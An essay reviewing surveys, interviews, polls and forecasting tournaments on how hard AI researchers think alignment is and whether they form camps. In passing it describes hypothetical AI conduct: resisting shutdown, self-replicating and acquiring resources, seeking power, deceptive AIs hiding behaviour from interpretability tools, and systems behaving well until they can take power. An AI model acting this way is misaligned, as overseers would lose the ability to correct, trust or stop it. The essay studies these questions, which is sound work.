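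A broader version of the objection is that simply asking about extinction may make it seem like a serious possibility. This is harder to test because every version of the question mentions extinction. Respondents could reject the idea by answering 0%, and many did in 2022. Grace also points out that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. AI Impacts chose that half at random and has published the anonymised data, so anyone could check whether that group gave lower estimates.

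Grace replied to Dietterich mostly by explaining why the question is worth asking. She told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out, though not at the expense of everything else. In the FAQ she adds that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would be reassuring if it were true. Even rough answers are enough to refute that claim, since they only have to reflect what researchers honestly think and needn't be accurate forecasts.

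This is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's other complaint, that respondents don't analyse the risks carefully and don't have to back up their predictions. In the introduction to its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts estimated that the whole survey would take about 15 minutes and asked people for their "current best guesses". Grace largely accepts this limitation. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks the best response is often to study the risks urgently and in more detail, rather than to act on the exact numbers.

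## What respondents said about how hard alignment is

Few surveys have asked researchers directly how hard alignment is. The two questions in Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* measure it only indirectly. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked machine-learning authors a direct question based on an argument by Stuart Russell.

### Russell's argument and the three questions

According to Russell, an advanced AI can be dangerous without being conscious if it is very good at choosing actions that achieve its goal. That goal may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it complete its task.

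Russell adds that when a system controls *n* quantities but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining quantities to extremes. For example, an AI that schedules lorries might control both the routes and the drivers' rest breaks, while its score depends only on delivery times. Rest delays deliveries and adds nothing to the score, so the highest-scoring schedule harms the drivers by giving them no rest, even though it follows the AI's instructions exactly.

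Respondents read a summary of this argument in Russell's words, then said whether it points at an important problem. They also said how valuable it is to work on the problem today and how hard the problem is, both compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, about 1,300 people answered each question. The table shows the answers on difficulty from the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys.

| Compared with other problems in AI | 2022 | 2023 |
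|---|---|---|
| Much harder | 26% | 21% |
| Harder | 31% | 36% |
| As hard | 29% | 30% |
| Easier | 9% | 10% |
| Much easier | 5% | 3% |

In both years, 57% of respondents chose "harder" or "much harder". The share choosing "much harder" fell by five percentage points, but that may be due to chance. If about 260 people answered in 2022, the number who answered a similar question about safety research, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in 13.

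In 2016, respondents most often said that alignment was about as hard as other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in the later surveys rated it as harder, more important and more urgent. Few machine-learning authors now think it is easier than the rest of AI.

### Why a hard problem may not come first

In 2023, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field", but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 39% thought it equally valuable and 30% less valuable. Since 57% thought it harder than other problems, at least a quarter of respondents must have thought it harder but not more valuable to work on.

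These answers are consistent, because a problem's difficulty can be a reason to work on something else. Suppose a hundred extra researchers would raise the chance of solving an ordinary problem by 50 percentage points, but the chance of solving alignment by only 2. Even if alignment were ten times as important, the researchers would do more good by working on the ordinary problem (50 × 1 = 50, against 2 × 10 = 20).

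The word "today" in the question also matters. A respondent may expect alignment to become urgent later but think researchers can't do much until they have the systems they need to align. That respondent would call the problem important and hard, but less valuable to work on now.

According to AI Impacts, about a third of respondents in 2016 thought the alignment problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. That share rose to 60% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Between the last two surveys, views on difficulty hardly changed, but the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Respondents may have come to see the work as more valuable because they thought they would need the results sooner, not because they thought the problem had become harder.

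Support for safety research in general is much broader. In 2023, 70% of respondents said society should prioritise it more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, including policy research and, for some respondents, work on bias. It also asked respondents to compare against current priorities, not other problems in AI, so they could think safety research gets too little attention without thinking Russell's problem should come first.

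### What "harder" leaves open

Because the scale is relative, it doesn't show how much work a respondent thinks alignment will take. One researcher might expect the other open problems in AI to take five years and alignment to take ten, and answer "harder". Another might expect both to take a century, and answer "as hard". The first researcher is far more optimistic about alignment, but their answer sounds more worrying.

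The "other problems in AI" have also changed. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents in 2016 expected machines to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. By October 2023, anyone could ask ChatGPT to do either. Respondents who noticed how quickly such problems were being solved might rate alignment as relatively harder without changing their view of alignment itself. Others might compare alignment only with the problems still unsolved, which are harder on average, and rate it as relatively easier. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise after 2016 reflects new views about alignment.

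A respondent could also answer "much harder" without being very worried if they expect alignment to be solved in time, for example in 20 years when they expect HLMI in 30.

Russell's problem is also broader than alignment with an owner's intentions, because he writes about "the values of the human race". A respondent who thinks it is easy to make an AI serve its owner, but very hard to say what humanity as a whole values, could answer "much harder".

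Finally, everyone read a summary of Russell's case for concern, with no counterargument, just before rating the problem. AI Impacts didn't ask a random group to rate the difficulty of alignment without the summary, so nobody knows how much it influenced the answers. Because the summary was the same each year, its influence matters more for the 57% figure than for comparisons between years.

Two other questions from 2023 specified a year instead of using a relative scale. AI Impacts asked 912 people whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Grace and colleagues report that 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. A smaller group estimated the chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, and their median answer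 was "even chance".

These forecasts are about one technical obstacle, so they are easier to interpret than the answer "harder". They suggest that many respondents expected it to take well over five years to understand AI systems reliably. But fully understanding a system may not be necessary to align it, and it isn't enough, because a system people understand can still have bad goals.

The 2043 question also covered ten other traits, including whether AI systems would "take actions to attain power". Respondents rated this the least likely of the 11, and only its median was below "even chance". That trait is close to Russell's claim that capable systems will try to acquire resources. Some respondents may therefore agree with him that the right goal is hard to specify but doubt that a system with the wrong goal would try to take over.

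### Reasons for thinking the problem is manageable

AI Impacts didn't ask the 13% who called the problem easier why they thought so. Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers are the best source of likely reasons. Gates interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came through recommendations. The interviewees were therefore similar to the people AI Impacts surveyed that summer.

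Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects, and explained that such wishes are hard to express mathematically. Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous.

Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. Fifty-eight rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both, though a questionnaire would have recorded only one answer from each of them.

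Gates and colleagues sorted the objections by theme. Some of the common ones were:

- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI.
- People will test systems and catch the faults before release.
- Designers won't choose objectives that cause the problem.
- AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so misaligned AI may be no worse.

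Only some of these objections express a belief that alignment is easy. The one about normal development comes closest, although it covers a wide mix of comments. A company can't sell an assistant that ignores its instructions, so it has a strong reason to make its products obey. That incentive works best for faults that show up in ordinary use. A system that behaves well until it has a chance to gain power would give its developers much less warning.

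The objection about testing also depends on whether faults are visible before release. People who say perfect alignment is unnecessary may agree that perfection is very hard but think much less is enough. The comparison with humans is about how bad misalignment would be, not how hard it is to prevent. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI, which is compatible with any view of how hard alignment is.

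The interviewees seem more sceptical than AI Impacts' respondents. About 42% of them never accepted the argument, while only 18% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey said that Russell's argument did not describe a real or important problem. The available answers probably explain part of the difference. AI Impacts let people call the problem "moderately important", which 24% did. Gates asked whether people accepted an argument that AI is dangerous, and someone could reject that conclusion while still thinking the technical problem important.

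Many interviewees were hearing the argument for the first time. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and 30 of the 55 who accepted the argument had not. If AI Impacts' respondents were similar, many of them rated the difficulty of a problem they had just read about for the first time.

Interviewees' fields may also have affected their views. Most of those who described their work as computer vision or language processing didn't accept the argument, while more than 60% of those in reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning researchers train systems by rewarding them, and often see the systems find unwanted ways to earn the reward. This could explain the difference, but the groups were small.

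The figures are rough for other reasons too. Gates didn't ask everyone the same questions. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody fully checked the work. Gates also argued during the interviews that the problem was real, and this seems to have persuaded people. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

### Whether alignment researchers think they are on track

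In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents generally disagreed that alignment research is on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also doubted that current research covers the plausible approaches well, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

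An answer of "not on track" reflects a researcher's view of difficulty more directly than a probability of extinction does, but researchers may give it for different reasons. They may think that the problem is very hard, that it is moderately hard but too few people are working on it, or that AGI will arrive too soon. AGI arriving very soon is a less likely reason here, because most respondents didn't expect it within five years. The survey results can't be used to distinguish between the other two.

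Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what the alignment community as a whole believes, then compared these guesses with the respondents' own answers.

| Topic | Respondents' own views | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Mostly doubtful | Mostly expects it |
| Alignment research and advancing AI capabilities | Mostly compatible | Incompatible |
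| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Less hopeful |
| Most promising research | Testing models and studying their inner workings; theory last | The same |

The optimism about progress is consistent with the pessimism about being on track, because a researcher can expect significant progress that still falls short of a solution.

Berg and colleagues designed the comparison to look for something like the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. On the first three topics, the pattern was closer to the reverse, because respondents thought the community disagreed with them. A researcher's impression of how pessimistic the field is may therefore be a poor guide to what colleagues would say in private.

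Another explanation is that respondents guessed the field's views correctly but were not typical of the field themselves. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. When asked about "the community", they may have pictured its senior or most outspoken members, who might be more pessimistic. Berg and colleagues found that stricter inclusion rules didn't change the main results, but such rules can't correct for the absence of people who never saw the post or ignored it.

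Experience seems to matter for at least one answer. About 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

Respondents ranked experiments on existing models above theoretical work, which gives some indication of the kind of work they think alignment needs. This preference fits the view that alignment is an engineering problem researchers can make steady progress on. Berg and colleagues suspect instead that people like this work because its results are quick and measurable. AE Studio has an interest in that explanation, since it pursues neglected approaches and says most of them would fall into the unpopular theoretical category.

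Some specialists have become more optimistic since then. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His new estimate is unusually informative about difficulty because it doesn't depend on future alignment research. Two people's views can't show how far the field as a whole has moved, and nobody seems to have repeated AE Studio's question about being on track.

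### The 2026 polls on alignment controversies

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in the summer of 2026. It also asked a panel of 14 researchers about 14 of the 15 second-round statements. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports 1,444 community votes, or about 96 per statement.

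Most of the statements concerned suffering, consciousness or animals. The one closest to alignment difficulty was about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal structure. In the community, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought that hiding would be likely only if developers trained strongly against the tools or gave the AI a lot of control over training.

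CaML's summary is that deceptive AIs "will evade" the tools, but the 84% agreed only that they "will be able to" hide things. Those voters could still expect developers to catch deceptive AIs in other ways, or not to build them.

The gap between the panel and the community doesn't reliably show how experts differ from amateurs. CaML acknowledges that its panel was probably more interested than most alignment researchers in animals and in *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. By one reader's count, about seven of the 14 panelists mainly worked on such topics or were unusually focused on them. Anyone on the forum could vote in the community poll, so it wasn't a sample of alignment researchers either.

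In its June round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked whether robust alignment requires "alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining", the first and longest stage of training a language model. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who also sat on the later panel, called this the wrong question. He doesn't expect any current approach to work, and thinks a successful one would look completely different.

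Brazilek replied that such a view counts as "disagree". So does the view that later training is enough by itself. Someone who thinks that developers already have the methods they need would therefore vote the same way as someone who thinks that nobody has found a method that could work.

The word "alignment" was also ambiguous. Dawn Drescher, another member of the later panel, pointed out that some people mean an AI that acts roughly like a well-intentioned person, while others mean something far more sophisticated that nobody knows how to build. Tidmarsh answered that CaML had left "robust alignment" vague on purpose, so that voters could include their own views on how hard alignment is. But this means two people who agree on how hard each goal would be to reach can still vote differently because they have different goals in mind.

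## Whether the disagreement falls into camps

In CaML's polls, people with opposite views of alignment could vote the same way, so a shared answer doesn't show that two researchers belong to the same camp.

Estimates that form separate clumps would be better evidence of camps, for example if half of a group answered about 2%, the other half about 60%, and hardly anyone in between. Wide dispersion alone doesn't show this, because answers can be spread evenly from 0% to 90%. Recruitment can also create a false gap. If organisers invite only people with estimates below 1% or above 10%, nobody in the group will fall between those figures, however estimates are distributed across the whole field.

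Because members of a camp share reasons, a person's answer to one question should also help predict their answers to others. But answers can predict each other without separate groups. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, yet most people are in the middle on both. Worry about AI could vary gradually too.

It also matters whether people still disagree after discussion. If two people disagree only because one knows something the other doesn't, talking should bring them closer. If they are still far apart after weeks of argument, they probably weigh the same evidence differently, although they may also be stubborn or loyal to their side.

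### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Karger, Tetlock and colleagues designed their tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, partly to see whether argument would change people's forecasts. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other large dangers. The rest were superforecasters, whose good record comes mostly from forecasting politics and economics two years ahead or less.

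According to a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay participants for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded those who came closest. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

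The table shows the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
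| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it was 200 times as high, though both medians were tiny.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people, even among the most active participants, changed their minds over months of argument, although they could earn money by persuading others.

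That difference seems to survive discussion, but some of the discussion was thin. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that most of their teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another had wanted calls to explore disagreements in depth and doubted that comment threads were adequate for this.

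The two groups also came from different communities. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were better at guessing what participants would predict, but mainly because they were good at guessing one another's forecasts. Hadshar suggests this could be because they are a small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

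Much of the gap may have little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. One reader of the results noted that experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio was 7.9. The gap in percentage points was much wider for AI, and the nuclear experts were not the same people as the AI experts. Still, the similar ratios suggest that the gap partly reflects a general difference in how readily the two groups expect catastrophes.

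Different views on when advanced AI will arrive explain some of the remaining disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AGI, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of little more than two. The later questions didn't repeat the detailed definition of extinction, so the comparison with the earlier medians is rough. A large part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly things could go wrong.

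Alignment was only one of six topics in the teams' written arguments. Forecasters with low estimates argued that safety research is growing and that AI may help with it. Those with high estimates argued that safety research is falling behind and that developers may get only a few attempts to align very capable systems. The teams also argued about whether AI would have any reason to kill people, whether it could reach those in remote places, and whether humans would put it in charge of critical systems.

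The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's near-term forecasts, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. AI progress was an exception. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three well-known tests, but the superforecasters did so more. On a mathematics test, for example, experts had given the actual result a probability of 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%. This is some evidence in favour of the experts' views on the speed of progress, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because people can foresee capable AI and still be wrong about how dangerous it is.

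### Two groups chosen to disagree

Some critics thought the tournament's participants had not spent enough time with each other's best arguments, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, describes the project.

They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. The concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

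The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group. A final questionnaire asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. Each group described the other's position much as that group's own members did, so ignorance of the opposing case probably doesn't explain what follows. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

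The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in the concerned participants' estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

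The organisers chose people because their views were far apart, so the gap between the medians isn't evidence of separate camps. The small gap between the groups' nearest estimates is more telling. By the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%. Within the concerned group, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

#### What would change their minds

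Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, events that people could check by 2030 and that might change participants' risk estimates. For the most promising cruxes, each participant estimated how likely the event was and said what their risk estimate would be if it happened.

Once a person has said how likely an event is and how high they would put the risk if it happened, their current estimate determines how high they should put the risk if it doesn't. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the risk at 20%, thinks an event is 35% likely, and would move to 28% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, she should move to about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is roughly 20. An event can only be a good crux if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the estimate noticeably.

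The table shows the median answers for five of the events. Without assuming any of these events, the typical concerned participant answered about 25% and the typical sceptic 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
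| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Testers find that leading AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%, but they disagreed about how much it would matter. The sceptics wouldn't change their estimate of the risk if one were found. The concerned participants would lower theirs from 25% to 2%, so they seem to have thought that most of the danger came from the lack of a solution.

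The answers do not establish that both groups thought alignment equally hard. The concerned side would have chosen the experts who decide whether a solution counts, so a sceptic might answer 5% because she expects those experts never to be satisfied. She might also think practical engineering will be enough without any theory. The sceptics listed among their best arguments that people will probably solve the problems of alignment and control, while the concerned participants listed that alignment is hard and nobody knows how to do it.

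Apart from a question about economic growth up to 2070, the most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned participants would too, but the sceptics' estimate would stay at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat such a change mainly as a sign that important new information has come out. This is fairly good evidence of camps, because the two groups differ in whose opinions they count as information.

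Of these events, the testers' discovery in the fourth row would bring the groups closest together. A positive result would raise the typical sceptic's estimate tenfold, and a negative result would somewhat reassure the concerned participants. On average, though, the gap between a typical pair should shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The figure is small partly because sceptics with very low estimates can't expect any question to move them far. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The organisers also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so the 5% doesn't limit how much a decade of events could change people's estimates.

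#### What remained after the cruxes

Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The typical concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the typical sceptic expected it in 2450.

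The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the death of half of humanity because of misaligned AI, and a severe fall in human well-being. The two groups nearly agreed on this question, although their medians for a catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150.

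The definition of existential catastrophe widened that gap. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but left out a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction. The institute had considered a broader definition but struggled to find one precise enough for forecasters. The definition explains only part of the gap, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100.

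Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

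These reasons go together, and they persisted through about two months of discussion, but they are mostly about how to forecast, and only some are about how hard alignment is. The institute also cautions that its groups "are not monoliths", since members of each disagreed about which dangers were most likely. With 22 hand-picked people, the project shows that opposing camps can exist, but not how many researchers belong to each.

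### Field's two worldviews

Severin Field looked for camps in a broader sample. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. To write the statements, he used a language model to extract objections from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, then turned the most common ones into claims.

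Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

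Field found these worldviews by calculating the correlation between the answers to each pair of statements. A correlation of 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other, and 1 or −1 means that it predicts the other exactly. He drew a line between two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance, then looked for groups of connected statements. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, because one answer then accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other.

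This method sorts statements rather than people. It shows that someone who thinks we can always turn AI off is also more likely to think the risks are overstated, but it doesn't show that most respondents belong to one camp or the other.

Field's own figures suggest that many respondents don't fall into a single camp. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is part of the "agent" view. About 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated, which is part of the "tool" view. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing with both is reasonable, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to worry about it.

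The spread of answers doesn't settle whether respondents fall into camps. If half had answered 1 and the other half 5, the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, would be 2. For the nine statements it was between 1.0 and 1.3, which rules out an even split between extremes. Two moderate camps answering 2 and 4 would produce a standard deviation of 1, but so could a single group centered on the middle. A better test would be a chart of how many people agreed with most of the "tool" statements, most of the "agent" statements or a mixture.

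#### Whether sceptics just know less

Field also asked how well people knew certain AI safety terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the usual name for an AI's tendency, in Russell's argument, to gather resources and keep running whatever its goal. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

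The causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The few safety researchers in the sample also affect the comparison. Only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, since each of their average scores is a whole number of sevenths. Their average of 1.29 on the statement about turning AI off is so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew what scalable oversight was, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. A smaller gap would remain, and it would depend on about four people.

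In a small experiment, Field had each respondent read one of four passages chosen at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary magazine article about AI, and then rate the statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the choice of passage made no clear difference. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings might have had more effect. But a five-minute excerpt can teach only a little about a field, and only 87 people continued past the reading.

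The sample can support the modest claim that beliefs about AI's goals, controllability and dangers are linked among the people who replied. It is too small and self-selected to show what share of AI experts hold each view. It also cannot show much about safety researchers, because most of those in the sample came from the same Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's project.

None of the nine statements is about how hard alignment is. The closest is about whether self-preservation drives will emerge spontaneously, and the groups hardly differed on it. Safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36. They differed much more on whether the risks are overstated, with averages of 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57 respectively. Safety researchers seem to differ from their colleagues more in how much they worry than in whether they expect AI systems to develop self-preservation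 drives.

Researchers might also be divided over several kinds of belief at once. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Field's scale can't separate these, because someone may disagree that risks are "overstated" either because she expects a different future from her colleagues or because she expects the same future and cares more about it.

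### Safety leaders in February 2026

Even if a divide separates the safety field from people outside it, those inside might still form several camps. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed upcoming attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published.

The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people, or 15% of respondents, answered 70% or more.

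The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a second, smaller group at 50% and above. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing separate clumps, but it has simpler explanations than camps. People who are very unsure often write 50%. The attendees also understood "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still have a major influence, even if today's kind of human is gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give answers on opposite sides of 50%.

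The question didn't mention AI either. One attendee thought full extinction was fairly hard to cause, and got most of their probability from the effects of new technology in general, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

The attendees agreed more closely on when AGI would arrive, which the organisers defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. As with Field's weakest links, that accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

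#### The split over spending

Expected AGI dates did matter for another question, which asked whether the field should spend more or less on various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average for misaligned AI taking over was −0.14, close to no change. But attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this problem, and those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards spending less.

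The split might reflect views about difficulty, since people who gave later dates may think researchers have enough time to solve alignment. They could also think that misalignment already gets a good share of the money. The most popular cause was preventing *people* from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more spending on it. Several attendees commented on how neglected the causes were, and one said that all the causes deserved more support but that their answers favoured the most neglected ones.

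A reader also pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one cause meant less for the rest, while others may have felt free to vote for more of everything. A vote for "less" on misaligned AI could come from someone who considers it the most serious danger.

#### The dispute over how well alignment is going

Attendees also directly disagreed about alignment in memos they wrote for one another. Some thought the problem might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that mattered, and that the same faults in much more capable systems would threaten humanity's existence.

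The memos are more relevant than the probabilities because their positions come with reasons and concern the difficulty of alignment itself. But the pessimistic position combines a claim about today's models with a prediction about future ones. An optimist could agree that current models have serious faults but expect developers to fix them before they become dangerous.

In the memos, attendees also disagreed about using AI to do alignment research. Some considered this a workable strategy, while others doubted that it amounted to more than building superintelligence and hoping for the best. The organisers summarised both disputes but did not count how many people took each side, so either dispute could be evenly split or involve only a few dissenters.

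### The argument about invitations

When the organisers published the results, one commenter objected that a single camp, people with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views, had dominated the guest list. EA is effective altruism, Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House is an office building in Oxford. He guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

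He worried that the poll reflected an echo chamber. In his account, the organisers invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, gave them memos by central members of the group promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The result would look like agreement among the field's leaders. His example was the popularity of spending on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, which several widely read memos had recommended.

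The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people with roughly those views, but thought the memos had less effect than the commenter implied. Soon after the memo platform opened, the organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some that they had first highlighted got fewer votes than others. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The organiser also said that disagreements about spending were part of the reason for running the survey.

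This is a reasonable answer about the memos, but not about the invitations. Another commenter replied that caring about existential risk doesn't make someone part of the group in question, and listed five others:

- people around MIRI
- the Pause AI movement, which campaigns to halt AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
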